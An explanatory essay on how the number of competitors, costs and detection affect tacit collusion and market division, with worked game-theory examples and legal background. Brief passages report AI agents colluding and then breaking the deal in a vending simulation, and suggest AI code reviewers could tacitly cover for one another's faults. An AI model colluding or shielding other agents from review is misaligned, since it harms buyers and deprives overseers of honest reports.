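# How the number of interacting AI agents affects the risk of tacit market division

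## Tacit collusion, market division and the question of numbers

Tacit collusion occurs when rivals hold back from competing without communicating or agreeing to do so, because each expects the others to hold back too. Suppose two firms sell identical cement and are the only ones able to supply two towns. If both compete in both towns, prices fall. They can avoid this by both charging a high price in both towns, or by each keeping to one town and charging a monopoly price there. Economists call the second approach market division, in which competitors each keep to their own products, customers or territory and leave the rest to the others.

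Buyers may pay the same price whether firms divide a market or share a high price, but cheating on a division is harder to hide, because the firm has to sell in another firm's territory rather than quietly give a discount. Stigler (1964), in *A Theory of Oligopoly*, rated assigning each buyer to a single seller second only to fixing market shares as a remedy for secret price-cutting. Findings about high prices therefore may not hold for divided markets, and most of the findings are about prices. Engel (2015), in *Tacit Collusion*, pooled 140 publications on laboratory markets but left out market division because he judged the research on it much less mature.

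Firms can also make either arrangement explicitly, by talking to each other. The US Federal Trade Commission's guide *Market Division or Customer Allocation* describes two chemical companies, one of which agreed not to sell in North America if the other would not sell in Japan. AI agents have made explicit deals as well. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by Andon Labs in which three language models ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to the other two. The bottles cost $1.50 and the agreed minimum was $2.15, according to the TechCrunch account that Reece (2026) quotes. After the others accepted, Sol broke the agreement by charging $2.14.

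Collusion is sustained by enforcement, which means that the other participants respond to cheating in a way that makes it unprofitable. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, add that the others must find it in their own interest to carry out the response. Collusion can be tacit because neither condition requires the participants to talk to each other.

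### Prices, quantities and profits

To say how far two firms are holding back, one has to know what they would earn if they did not hold back, and what they would earn if they did so perfectly. Lin, Ojha and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents*, had pairs of language models sell two products, with a demand curve that gives round figures: the price is 100 minus half the total quantity on sale. Let each town follow that curve, and let every unit cost either firm 40. (In the experiment costs were 40 or 50.)

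Under price competition, or Bertrand competition, each firm sets a price and buyers choose the cheaper one. Each firm gains by slightly undercutting any rival price above 40, so the price falls to 40 and neither firm makes a profit. Under quantity competition, or Cournot competition, each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price depends on the total. If one firm supplies 40 units to the town, the other does best by supplying 40 too. The 80 units then sell at a price of 60, and each firm makes a profit of 800 there.

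These outcomes are the Nash levels of the two markets, meaning the price, output or profit reached when each competitor does the best it can for the current round, given what the others do. The towns and costs are the same in both markets, so the gap between 40 and 60 comes from whether the firms choose prices or quantities. Kreps and Scheinkman showed that price competition produces the quantity result if firms commit to an output first.

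The monopoly level is the price, output or profit at which the competitors' joint profit is highest. In each town, that means selling 60 units at a price of 70, for a joint profit of 1,800. At the Nash level of quantity competition, joint profit is 1,600. The collusion index places observed profit on a scale where 0 is the Nash level and 1 is the monopoly level. If the firms settle on a price of 65, they earn 1,750 together and the index is 0.75.

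Collusion indices differ in which outcome they count as zero, and this matters when comparing studies. Engel's index starts from the fully competitive outcome, where price equals marginal cost. He applies it to a 1963 experiment in which groups of three students chose quantities. Output would have been 60 under full competition, 45 at the Nash level and 30 at the joint-profit maximum. The students produced 48.1 on average, which is about 40 per cent collusion on Engel's scale. Measured from the Nash level, the same output scores about −0.2, meaning that the students competed slightly harder than theory predicts.

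The discount factor measures an agent's patience. It is the weight, from 0 to 1, that the agent gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's. At 0.9, a profit of 100 next round is worth 90 now. Suppose the two firms compete on price and split a town's customers at a price of 70, each earning 900 per round. If one firm charged 69.99, it would take nearly the whole 1,800 once, then earn nothing after its rival permanently cut its price to cost. Cheating does not pay if the discount factor is at least 0.5, which is the critical discount factor for two price-setting firms. Ivaldi and colleagues use the critical discount factor to gauge how easy collusion is, because firms need less patience to collude when it is lower.

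### Measuring division

Profit cannot show whether two firms have raised prices side by side or split the map. For that, researchers use the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squared market shares. Two firms with half of a town's sales each give 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. If one firm has the whole town, the HHI is 1. The cement firms' options then look like this, with quantity competition as the baseline:

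| What the two firms do | Price in each town | Each firm's profit from both towns | Collusion index | HHI in each town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compete in both towns | 60 | 1,600 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Share both towns at the monopoly price | 70 | 1,800 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Keep to one town each, at the monopoly price | 70 | 1,800 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep to one town each, at the old price | 60 | 1,600 | 0 | 1 |

The HHI does not detect price collusion, and it can reach its maximum even when buyers pay no more than before. A study of market division therefore needs to measure prices as well as the HHI.

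The HHI also has to be compared with the right baseline, because ordinary competition gives firms unequal shares when their costs differ. If a unit costs one firm 40 and the other 50, the lower-cost firm takes about 64 per cent of the town at the Nash level, and the HHI is 0.54. The index also has to be calculated separately for each town. When sales are pooled over both towns, each firm has half of the total, and the HHI stays at 0.5 however completely the firms have divided the towns. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on collusion among language-model sellers, accordingly computes the index product by product, and gives its minimum as 1 divided by the number of firms. The minimum is 0.33 with three firms and 0.25 with four, so some of the fall in the HHI when a firm joins is due only to the lower minimum.

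In Stigler's theory, the same sum indicates how likely collusion is to work, because a few large sellers can spot a price-cutter more easily than many small ones can. Lin and colleagues instead read it as a sign that division has already happened.

### Why competition law seldom reaches the tacit form

Competition law prohibits agreements, and tacit collusion involves none. If the cement firms promise to stay out of each other's towns, they commit an offence that the FTC lists among those that are almost always illegal. They have probably broken no law if each stays at home merely because it has noticed that incursions bring reprisals. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Brooke Group Ltd. v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp* (1993), called tacit collusion "not in itself unlawful". *Tacit Agreement Under Section 1 of the Sherman Act* (2017) states that mere interdependence is legal no matter how much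 it raises prices, and the Court's 2007 Twombly decision treats parallel conduct alone as inadequate proof of conspiracy.

European law draws a similar line. Article 101 of the EU treaty applies only to an agreement, a decision by an association of firms, or a "concerted practice", which the European Commission defines as coordination that stops short of agreement but knowingly replaces the risks of competition with cooperation. Firms may still adapt intelligently to what their rivals do, as Mondaq's *Overview of the EU Commission's Guidance on Information Exchange* explains, but they may not have direct or indirect contact for that purpose. Prohibiting the adaptation itself would be awkward, because a court can hardly order a firm to set its prices as though its rival did not exist.

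Software can supply the missing contact. 何 (2026), in *AI演算法定價恐涉壟斷*, reports that on 29 July 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit found it plausible that casino hotels in Atlantic City had colluded through Rainmaker, a pricing program they shared. The guests who sued say that the hotels gave it private data on rates and occupancy and followed its suggestions up to 90 per cent of the time. The US Justice Department tells companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go, according to Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026). That advice helps where competitors share a program or pool their data, but a court would have much less evidence to consider if separate agents each learned, from public prices alone, not to compete with one another.

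### How many is few?

If the law cannot forbid tacit collusion, the number of competitors becomes one of the main safeguards against it, and merger control relies on that safeguard. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) quotes the classic argument, which the economist Edward Chamberlin made in 1933. When there are only two sellers, each can see that a price cut will hurt the other and that the other will respond. So neither cuts, and the price settles at the monopoly level, although "the sellers are entirely independent". In a large group, one firm's price cut costs each rival very little, so the firm has less reason to expect a response.

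Stigler went further and took it as a fact that "collusion is impossible for many firms". He explained this by the difficulty of detecting cheating. Rivals have to infer a secret discount from the customers they lose, and a firm that takes a few customers from each rival can make those losses look like chance. By his calculation, the total gain from undetected cheating rises roughly in proportion to the number of rivals.

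Stigler's own data gave the idea only weak support. Among 53 American cities in 1939, newspaper advertising rates were about 5 per cent above average where there was one evening paper and about 5 per cent below where there were two. Across 345 radio stations, in counties with 1 to 13 stations, advertising prices were only about 5 per cent lower where there were twice as many stations, and the estimate was less than twice its standard error. Stigler concluded that prices did not respond much to the number of rivals, and pointed out that in his theory the number of buyers and the relative sizes of firms mattered just as much.

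Prices are a doubtful test of collusion in any case, because they fall as the number of firms rises even when nobody colludes. When a third cement firm enters under quantity competition, the Nash price drops from 60 to 55. The number effect is the change in collusion when the number of competitors changes, so one has to measure collusion against the Nash level for each number of firms.

The most quoted threshold comes from Selten's (1973) *A simple model of imperfect competition, where 4 are few and 6 are many*. It is of limited use here because Selten assumed that firms could sign unbreakable quota agreements, so the result concerns the incentive to join a cartel and leaves out the problem of holding a tacit arrangement together. The threshold for tacit collusion may be lower. Davies and Olczak found that the European Commission, when it judged whether a merger would lead to tacit collusion,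 seemed to worry only about markets left with two firms of fairly similar size. Prosecuted cartels, whose members could talk, had six members on average. This comparison between a regulator's predictions and the cartels that were caught is indirect, but it suggests that talking lets larger groups collude.

### From sellers to reviewers

The question of numbers now applies to AI because software agents have begun to act as sellers. Even simple pricing algorithms can raise prices, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) reports, and language models make a wider range of decisions. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in company offices where language-model agents choose the stock, suppliers and prices. In June 2026 the company's co-founder told Fortune (2026) that AI agents hire staff and manage supply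 chains for real businesses. A market with two such agents competing is as small as Chamberlin's. In one of Lin and colleagues' runs, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 that could not communicate ended with one product each, at an HHI of 1. All of their experiments used two agents, so they don't show what would happen with a third.

Developers also use small groups of AI agents to check each other's work. For example, one agent writes a piece of code and another looks for faults in it, and later they change places. Every extra reviewer takes time and computing power, which keeps such groups small. The agents may fall into mutual leniency, each not reporting the others' faults. This resembles the two cement firms staying out of each other's towns, because each party leaves the other alone and this harms someone outside the arrangement. But reviewers have no prices to raise or customers to divide,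 and whether an agent gains anything from another's silence depends on how its developers reward it.

Two questions remain. Does adding agents prevent tacit division, as economists have long believed that adding sellers prevents high prices? And does the answer for sellers, who compete for profit, also apply to reviewers, whose task is to find fault?

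## How each added competitor changes the gain from cheating

Whether a firm gains by cheating on a tacit arrangement depends on three payoffs. The firm earns C per round while everyone colludes, D in the one round in which it cheats and the others have not yet reacted, and N in every later round, after the others have stopped colluding and the market has moved to the Nash level, where D > C > N.

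Cheating brings in an extra D − C at once. From the next round on, the firm earns N instead of C, so it loses C − N every round. With a discount factor of δ, a loss of 1 in every future round is worth δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which adds up to δ/(1 − δ). Cheating therefore does not pay if

D − C ≤ (C − N) × δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (D − C)/(D − N).

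The right-hand side is the critical discount factor.

In one example, two firms choose quantities in a market where the price is 100 minus the total quantity and each unit costs 1. Joint profit is highest when they sell a total of 49.5 units at a price of 50.50. Each firm then sells 24.75 units and earns 1,225, which is C. If one firm cheats while the other still sells 24.75, the cheater does best by selling about 37.1 units. The price drops to 38.13, and the cheater earns 1,378, which is D. After that, each firm sells 33 units at a price of 34 and earns 1,089, which is N. Cheating therefore earns a firm an extra 153 once and costs it 136 in every later round, so the critical discount factor is 153/(153 + 136), or 0.53.

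### From two competitors to five

When n firms set prices for identical goods and split the monopoly profit M equally, each earns M/n. As in the two-firm cement example, a cheater earns all of M for one round and nothing afterwards, so the critical discount factor is (M − M/n)/M, which simplifies to (n − 1)/n.

For quantity competition, A is the gap between the highest price any buyer would pay and the unit cost (99 in the example). Colluding firms sell A/2 in total, so each sells A/(2n) and earns A²/(4n). A cheater's best output is half of what remains after subtracting the other firms' sales from A, which is A(n + 1)/(4n), and its profit is the square of that output. At the Nash level, each firm earns A²/(n + 1)². Substituting these profits into the condition and simplifying gives (n + 1)²/((n + 1)² + 4n).

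The profits below are for quantity competition in the example market. The last two columns compare the thresholds for firms that share a market (a divided market has different thresholds).

| Firms | Colluding (C) | Cheating once (D) | Nash level (N) | Critical discount factor, quantities | Critical discount factor, prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,225 | 1,378 | 1,089 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 817 | 1,089 | 613 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
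| 4 | 613 | 957 | 392 | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 490 | 882 | 272 | 0.64 | 0.80 |

A third firm raises the threshold by 0.17 when firms set prices and by only 0.04 when they set quantities. The increase is larger with price-setting because a price-cutter gets the whole market however many rivals it has, so D stays at 2,450 while each firm's share of the collusive profit shrinks. Cheating doubles a firm's profit for a round when there are two firms and multiplies it by five when there are five. The punishment can't get harsher to offset this, because profit after the breakdown is already zero with two firms.

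When firms compete on quantity, a cheater cannot take over its rivals' sales because their output is already on the market. Every unit the cheater adds also lowers the price of all its other units. With five firms, cheating raises a firm's profit by 80 per cent, compared with 400 per cent under price competition. The punishment also grows with the number of firms. After collusion breaks down, each firm loses 11 per cent of its collusive profit per round if there are two firms and 44 per cent if there are five.

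Falling below the threshold also matters less when firms compete on quantity. Price-setting firms below it cannot sustain any price above cost, although Ivaldi and colleagues warn that this all-or-nothing result is specific to the simplest model. Quantity-setting firms can still agree to restrict output by a smaller amount, which leaves each firm less to gain from cheating. At a discount factor of 0.5, three firms cannot hold output at the monopoly level of 16.5 units each, but they can hold it at 17.7, which gives a collusion index of 0.98. Five firms can still reach 0.92. In this market, then, the effect of additional firms on the gain from cheating hardly reduces the level of collusion they can sustain.

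Unequal shares can hinder collusion more than an extra firm does. Ivaldi and colleagues show that, in the price-setting model, a firm with a share s of the collusive profit needs a discount factor of at least 1 − s to keep colluding. If two firms split the market 70 to 30, the smaller one needs 0.70, while each of three equal firms needs about 0.67.

These thresholds probably don't often prevent ordinary businesses from colluding. A discount factor is 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per round, so two price-setting firms can collude at any rate up to 100 per cent per round, three at up to 50 per cent and five at up to 25 per cent. A firm that borrows at 10 per cent a year and resets its prices monthly has a discount factor of about 0.992. By the formula, more than a hundred such firms could hold the monopoly price. Hardly anyone believes that, so if large groups do fail to collude,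 impatience is unlikely to be the main reason.

The exception is a market where firms rarely interact. Ivaldi and colleagues cite the US government, which has bought vaccines in bulk to make each contract more tempting and delay any retaliation until the next one.

### Telling cheating from bad luck

So far we have assumed that the other competitors notice cheating immediately. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) uses a dice game to show why cheating can be hard to notice. A player who expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 and loses 20 may just be unlucky, but one who expects to lose 300 out of 1,000 and loses 400 should suspect the die.

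Stigler calculated how much a firm could gain by secretly cutting its price before its rivals became suspicious. He assumed that a firm suspects a rival when it loses unusually many customers and that rival gains unusually many, with one standard deviation above the average as the cut-off. If there are 100 buyers and nine in ten normally return to the same seller, a cheater with one rival can add about 4 per cent to its sales without arousing suspicion. With two rivals it can take 6 per cent from each, or 12 per cent in all, and with four rivals the total is about 22 per cent.

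The step from two sellers to three is proportionally the largest. When there are only two, any customer one seller loses must have gone to the other, but when there are three, the seller can't be sure where the customer went.

Rivals can reduce this doubt by comparing records. In Stigler's example with ten firms, a lone price-cutter can gain about 50 per cent unnoticed, but only 29 per cent if the other nine pool what they know. Firms that collude tacitly cannot pool information, so an extra competitor should hurt them more than it hurts a cartel whose members talk.

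Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied firms that cannot tell whether anyone has cheated. The firms choose quantities and see only the market price, which depends on their total output and on random swings in demand. Whenever the price falls below a set trigger, they all produce the Nash quantity for a fixed number of rounds and then resume colluding.

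In equilibrium nobody cheats, because extra output would make a price war more likely. Price wars still break out when demand is weak. The firms know that weak demand is the cause, but they must go through with the price war because cheating would otherwise be profitable. In one illustration, with figures close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s, a ten-week price war breaks out about once a year even though no firm cheats. The price war punishes every firm because they cannot single out a suspect.

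Green and Porter did not work out how the number of firms changes this, but a simpler model in Ivaldi and colleagues is easy to extend. Two firms set prices, and each sees only its own sales. In each round, there is a probability µ that there are no buyers. A firm that sells nothing cannot tell whether demand has vanished or its rival has undercut it, so it has to start a price war in both cases. Even if price wars last forever, which is the strongest deterrent, the discount factor must be at least 1/(2(1 − µ)) for collusion to hold.

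For n firms, the same steps give a threshold of (n − 1)/n divided by 1 − µ. If demand vanishes in one round out of five (µ = 0.2), the thresholds for two, three and four firms rise from 0.50, 0.67 and 0.75 to 0.63, 0.83 and 0.94. For five firms the threshold reaches 1, so they cannot collude however patient they are. Random demand can therefore limit the size of a colluding group even when the firms are patient enough to collude under steady demand.

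### Why Selten's dividing line falls at five

A firm may also prefer to stay outside an arrangement and let the others restrain themselves. In Selten's 1973 model of this choice, each firm first decides whether to take part in cartel talks, without knowing what the others will do. The participants then propose output quotas, which become binding if every member of a proposed group has put forward the same ones. Finally, all the firms choose their outputs.

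The market in the table has the same form as his, so its numbers show where the line comes from. A cartel of all the firms shares a profit of 2,450. If one firm stays out, the rest still do best by selling 49.5 units in total. The outsider then sells 24.75 units and earns 613, whatever the number of firms. A member of the full cartel earns 817 if there are three firms, 613 if there are four and 490 if there are five. A firm therefore earns less by staying out if there are three firms, the same if there are four and more if there are five.

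In Selten's solution, every firm joins the cartel when there are four or fewer firms. With five, each firm joins with a probability of 0.53, and an effective cartel forms 22 per cent of the time, usually with one firm outside it. With six, an effective cartel forms about 1 per cent of the time.

This sharp drop depends on the binding quotas. The outsider can count on its 613 because the cartel members have bound themselves not to raise output, whether to punish it or to cheat one another. Without binding quotas, and with repeated rounds, the other four could respond to an outsider by abandoning the arrangement, which would leave it with the Nash profit of 272. The critical discount factor for quantity competition also rises gradually, with no break at five, from 0.61 with four firms to 0.64 with five and 0.67 with six. Selten expected the threshold to move if costs or demand took a different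 form.

Firms in a larger group may even have more to gain from colluding, as Werden and Baumann (1986) showed for quantity competition. In the table, a firm's collusive profit exceeds its Nash profit by 136 with two firms, 204 with three, 221 with four and 218 with five. The gap grows at first because an extra competitor reduces the Nash profit by more than it reduces a firm's share of the monopoly profit. A fourth firm therefore need not weaken the incentive to collude, although the larger gain doesn't make collusion any easier to sustain.

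### Settling on the same arrangement

Patient firms that can see everything their rivals do still have to arrive at the same arrangement out of many possible ones. According to the folk theorem, when the same players repeat a game indefinitely and are sufficiently patient, they can, under mild conditions, sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. For price-setting firms in the example market, that includes every shared price above the cost of 1 and up to the monopoly price of 50.50. Charging a price equal to cost in every round is also an equilibrium.

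Members of a cartel can agree on a price by talking. Firms that collude tacitly have to guess what price the others will set, and a single firm that guesses too low brings the price down for everyone. Suppose each firm independently has an even chance of trying a high price in a given round. Two firms will both try it in one round out of four, but five firms will all try it in only one round out of 32. Real firms watch each other and adjust, so these odds are only an illustration.

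Ivaldi and colleagues also expect larger groups of firms to have more trouble finding an obvious common price or division of sales, particularly if the firms differ in size. They admit that economists have written little about this. Green and Porter thought their own scheme was complicated enough that it was natural to assume an explicit agreement, although a tacit one was logically possible.

The critical discount factor is a condition for collusion to last once it exists. It doesn't measure how likely firms or algorithms are to start colluding. The theory is consistent with two very patient sellers competing hard in every round.

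The derivation also assumes that the others respond to cheating. If they don't, the cheater earns D in every round instead of N, so cheating is profitable no matter how patient the cheater is. Some AI agents do not punish cheating, so if prices stay high among them, the critical discount factor cannot explain why.

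## How competitors can divide markets without talking

The critical discount factors calculated so far apply to firms that sell in the same market at a high price. In a divided market, each firm earns a monopoly profit in its own territory. It can cheat by entering another firm's territory, but then it risks losing its own monopoly in return. The effect of adding firms depends on how the profit at home, the gain from cheating, and the loss from retaliation change.

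### Mutual forbearance

Large firms meet in many markets, so one that attacks another in a single market has little to gain there and a lot to lose from retaliation in the rest. Economists call the resulting restraint mutual forbearance, an idea that goes back to *Conglomerate Bigness as a Source of Power* (Edwards, 1955). Edwards's examples include firms that stay out of a product line another large firm has developed, and firms that turn away a large rival's important customers even when those customers approach them. Large firms seldom show the same restraint towards small, specialised firms, which cannot retaliate.

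Edwards expected the restraint to become more conspicuous as firms spread across more products and places, which is also when a firm is less likely to dominate any one market. Someone who counts only the sellers in a single market could therefore miss it. His evidence was a set of examples, and he admitted that he could not measure how common the behaviour was.

*Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior* (Bernheim and Whinston, 1990) shows that when firms and markets are identical, meeting in more markets does not make collusion easier to sustain, because a firm that expects retaliation everywhere may as well attack everywhere at once. Suppose n identical firms set prices in n identical markets and share the monopoly profit M in each. Each firm earns M/n per market, or M in total, each round. If it undercuts its rivals in every market, it earns nM for one round and nothing afterwards. The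 critical discount factor is (nM − M)/nM, or (n − 1)/n, the same as in a single market, because meeting in n markets multiplies both the gain from undercutting and the loss from retaliation by n.

Dividing the markets doesn't help these firms either. A firm with one market to itself also earns M, and earns nM in the round in which it undercuts everyone else. The threshold is therefore (n − 1)/n again, provided the other firms don't expect the undercutting.

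Contact across markets does help firms sustain collusion when the markets differ. Suppose two price-setting firms are alone in one market and face a third firm in another of equal value. Taken separately, collusion requires a discount factor of at least 0.50 in the first market and 0.67 in the second. The two firms can give the third firm 40 per cent of the second market and keep 30 per cent each, because the risk of losing their profits in the first market deters them from undercutting each other. Collusion is then sustainable in both markets at a discount factor of 0.60, so contact in the first market partly offsets the effect of the third competitor in the second.

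It also helps when the firms differ, and this case matters more for market division. If each firm has lower costs in a different market, the firms can develop what Bernheim and Whinston call spheres of influence, where each firm dominates the market in which its costs are lower.

### Two firms and two goods

A small example shows how much a cost difference can matter. It uses the cement towns' demand curve (a price of 100 minus half the quantity on sale) and both costs used by Lin and colleagues. Each firm makes one of two goods at a cost of 40 per unit and the other at 50, and each has the lower cost for a different good. The firms choose quantities. The thresholds are illustrative calculations, not measurements of anyone's behaviour.

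If each firm sells only the good it makes more cheaply, it has that market to itself, like a cement firm that is the only seller in a town. Each firm then sells 60 units per round at a price of 70 and earns 1,800.

If both firms sell both goods at the Nash level, the price of each good is 63.33. Each firm earns 1,089 from selling 46.7 units of the good it makes more cheaply and 356 from selling 26.7 units of the other, for a total profit of 1,444.

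If one firm invades while the other still sells 60 units, the invader's best choice is to add 20 units, which lowers the price to 60 and earns a profit of 10 × 20 = 200. If the division then collapses permanently, the invader loses 1,800 − 1,444 = 356 in every later round. The critical discount factor is 200/(200 + 356) ≈ 0.36.

With all costs at 50, a division is much harder to sustain. Each firm earns 1,250 under division and 1,111 at the Nash level. An invasion now brings in 312.5, because the invader no longer has a cost disadvantage, and the collapse of the division costs it only 139 per round. The threshold discount factor rises to 0.69. The same two firms could sustain sharing both markets at the monopoly price with a discount factor of only 0.53, so sharing is easier than division for identical firms that choose quantities.

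The cost difference reverses this ranking. If the firms with unequal costs each sold 30 units of each good at a price of 70, they would earn 1,500 each. Cheating would add 125 and the collapse would reduce profit by 56 per round, so the threshold for sharing would be 0.69, compared with 0.36 for division. With half the cost advantage (costs of 45 and 50), the threshold for division is 0.49, still below the 0.53 at which identical firms can share. With costs of 49 and 50, it is 0.64.

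In this example, three-quarters of what the firms gain from dividing the markets comes from lower production costs rather than higher prices. At the Nash level, the higher-cost firm makes 26.7 units of each good at a cost of 50 per unit. Leaving those units to the lower-cost firm saves 267 per good, compared with a total gain of 356 per firm. An outsider could easily take the division for sensible specialisation, and would be partly right.

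Buyers still lose. Their consumer surplus, the difference between what they are willing to pay and what they pay, falls 33% from its Nash level, from 1,344 to 900 per good.

### From two firms to five

The example extends to n firms and n goods. Each firm makes one good at a cost of 40 and the others at 50, and no two firms have the same low-cost good. Every firm still earns 1,800 under division. A firm that invades the others' markets can enter all n − 1 at once and earn 200 in each, so its immediate gain is 200 with two firms and 800 with five.

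A collapse also costs the invader more as the number of firms grows, because more rivals would enter its home market. A firm's total profit across all goods at the Nash level is 1,444 with two firms, 1,200 with three, 1,032 with four and 911 with five. With three firms, for example, an invasion gains 400 once and costs 600 in every later round, so the threshold is 400/(400 + 600) = 0.40.

The table compares critical discount factors for firms that choose quantities. "Home advantage" means costs of 40 at home and 50 elsewhere.

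| Firms | Sharing all markets, equal costs | Division, equal costs | Division, home advantage | Division, home advantage, one invasion at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.18 |

Five firms with a home advantage need less patience to keep to their own goods (0.47) than two identical firms need to share a high price (0.53). Adding firms makes division harder when firms have a home advantage, but going from two firms to five matters much less than whether they have that advantage. With equal costs, the number of firms hardly matters, because the temptation to cheat and the punishment for it grow at about the same rate.

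The last column assumes that a firm can enter only one foreign market at a time, perhaps because it has to build a depot or win a licence first. The immediate gain is then 200 regardless of the number of firms. If every other firm responds by entering the invader's home market, the punishment still grows with each additional firm, so a division becomes easier to sustain. This is a strong assumption, because it requires firms to respond even when their own markets were not invaded. If only the invaded firm responds, and no further entry follows, the threshold stays at 0.36 for any number of firms.

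Buyers can affect how many territories a cheat can reach at once. In *Collusive Market Allocations*, Iossa, Loertscher and colleagues model suppliers who repeatedly bid for contracts and divide the customers among themselves. In their model, one defence against such schemes is for buyers to purchase simultaneously. Purchasing at different times, which some people believed would hinder the schemes, shows no such benefit. This fits the arithmetic above, since a supplier that can win every contract on the same day has more to gain from cheating than one that must start with a single contract and then face the others' response.

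A milder punishment can also sustain the division when firms have a home advantage. The thresholds in the table assume that firms never return to the division after an invasion. Suppose instead that they compete everywhere for one round and then withdraw to their own markets. With two firms, the invader gains 200 and loses 356 in the next round, so a discount factor of 0.56 is enough to deter it. With five firms, the required discount factor is 0.90, and with six, none is high enough. This short punishment cannot deter even two identical firms, because the invader gains 312.5 and loses only 139 in the round of competition.

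These results depend on the firms choosing quantities. If the firms with a home advantage set prices instead, an invader that undercuts the price of 70 takes the whole market and earns 1,200. After the division collapses, each firm can still sell the good it makes at lower cost for just under 50, its rivals' cost, and earn 1,000. The threshold for division is 0.60 with two firms, 0.75 with three, 0.82 with four and 0.86 with five. These thresholds are higher than those for identical price-setting firms because the home advantage makes the punishment less severe. For surprise attacks under price competition, these results support the traditional view that having more firms protects buyers.

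### When the resident firm sees the invader coming

The assumption that an invader can make sales before its rivals react is questionable. A firm can cut a price overnight, but to enter a new town it may have to rent premises, hire staff and advertise. Byford and Gans (2014), in *Collusion at the Extensive Margin*, built a model around this delay. In each round, firms choose which markets to enter, see who has entered where, and then set prices or quantities. Entry can still surprise the resident firm, but that firm can adjust its price or quantity before the invader makes a sale.

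When firms compete on price, the resident cuts its price to meet the newcomer, both sell at cost, and the invader earns nothing. Because invading brings no short-term gain, the critical discount factor for dividing markets is close to zero for any number of firms. For n identical firms sharing a market at a high price, it is (n − 1)/n. In this model, five price-setting firms with a discount factor of 0.6 could therefore stay out of each other's territories but could not share a market at a high price.

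Under quantity competition, the invader earns more when the resident has early warning. In the example with all costs at 50, a resident taken by surprise still sells 50 units, and the invader earns 312.5. A resident that has seen the invader arrive does best by cutting back to 33.3 units, and the invader earns 556. The threshold for two firms rises from 0.69 to 0.80. Byford and Gans accordingly find that sharing a market is more stable than staying out when firms compete on quantity, whatever their number.

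A home advantage narrows this gap, but division still gets harder as the number of firms grows. With costs of 40 at home and 50 elsewhere, the thresholds for division after visible entry are 0.50, 0.54, 0.58 and 0.62 for two, three, four and five firms. Only the two-firm figure is below 0.53, the threshold for two identical firms to share. The finding that five firms divide more easily than two can share therefore depends on the invader arriving before the resident can cut its output.

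Byford and Gans also state that each additional member makes a division less stable, but their formula doesn't always support this. For identical firms with the straight-line demand used here, it gives 0.80, 0.78, 0.79 and 0.80 for two, three, four and five firms. Each new member adds a territory to invade but also reduces what every firm would earn after a collapse.

The cost of entering a market and the cost of staying in it both favour division over sharing. In the two-firm example with a home advantage, if a surprise invasion required a one-off outlay of 100, the immediate gain would be halved and the threshold would fall from 0.36 to 0.22. Belleflamme and Bloch (2008), in *Sustainable collusion on separate markets*, showed that two quantity-setting firms find market division easier to sustain than production quotas when the fixed cost of serving a market is large, and harder when it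 is small. In the example with all unit costs at 50, division becomes easier to sustain than quotas at a fixed cost of about 74 per market per round, about 12 per cent of what a firm earns in each market when the two firms share them.

### Identifying the cheat

When firms share a high price, each additional firm makes it harder to tell who has cheated. Dividing the market largely removes this problem. A firm knows that any other seller in its territory is cheating, and it can usually see who that seller is, even in a market with four or five firms.

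Byford and Gans illustrate the point with two newspaper publishers on the Murray River in South Australia. Rural Press noticed from advertisements that Waikerie had begun selling its paper and advertising space in the town of Mannum. It wrote to Waikerie that if this continued, it might have to expand into areas it had not traditionally served. Waikerie then left Mannum. The Australian courts treated this as an anti-competitive agreement and fined both publishers, but without the letter there would have been little to prosecute. The Twombly decision concerned regional telephone companies that likewise stayed out of each other's territories.

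Because the victim can identify the cheat, it can punish that firm alone, without the general price war of Green and Porter's model. Byford and Gans consider firms that sometimes enter a rival's territory by mistake, for example because a keen manager doesn't know the firm should stay out. They compare a general war with retaliation by only the victims against only the intruder. With three or more firms, the limited response draws each firm into fewer fights and so can raise expected profits, but it deters deliberate invasion less. The firms do better still if the victim retaliates by entering markets in proportion to the number it lost.

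Firms can compete in one market while dividing others. Byford and Gans suggest that firms may leave a very large market open to everyone and divide only the smaller ones, because a firm shut out of the large market would be tempted to enter it whatever the consequences. For example, firms might compete in a city and avoid each other in the surrounding towns. Someone who measured competition only in the city would miss this division.

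### Who gets which territory

To begin dividing a market, firms also need to settle on who goes where, whereas firms that share a high price need to settle on a number. There are n! ways to assign n territories to n firms, one each, so there are 2 ways for two firms, 6 for three, 24 for four and 120 for five. If each firm picked a territory at random, they would all pick different ones 50 per cent of the time with two firms, 22 per cent with three, 9 per cent with four and 4 per cent with five. Firms can try again after a clash, so these odds only indicate how the difficulty grows with the number of firms.

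When many assignments are possible, a cue that every firm can see makes one of them the obvious choice. Cost is such a cue if each firm knows, or can find out from its own profits, which good it makes most cheaply. In the example with a home advantage, the cost difference both points to the assignment and makes it easier to sustain, benefits that identical firms lack.

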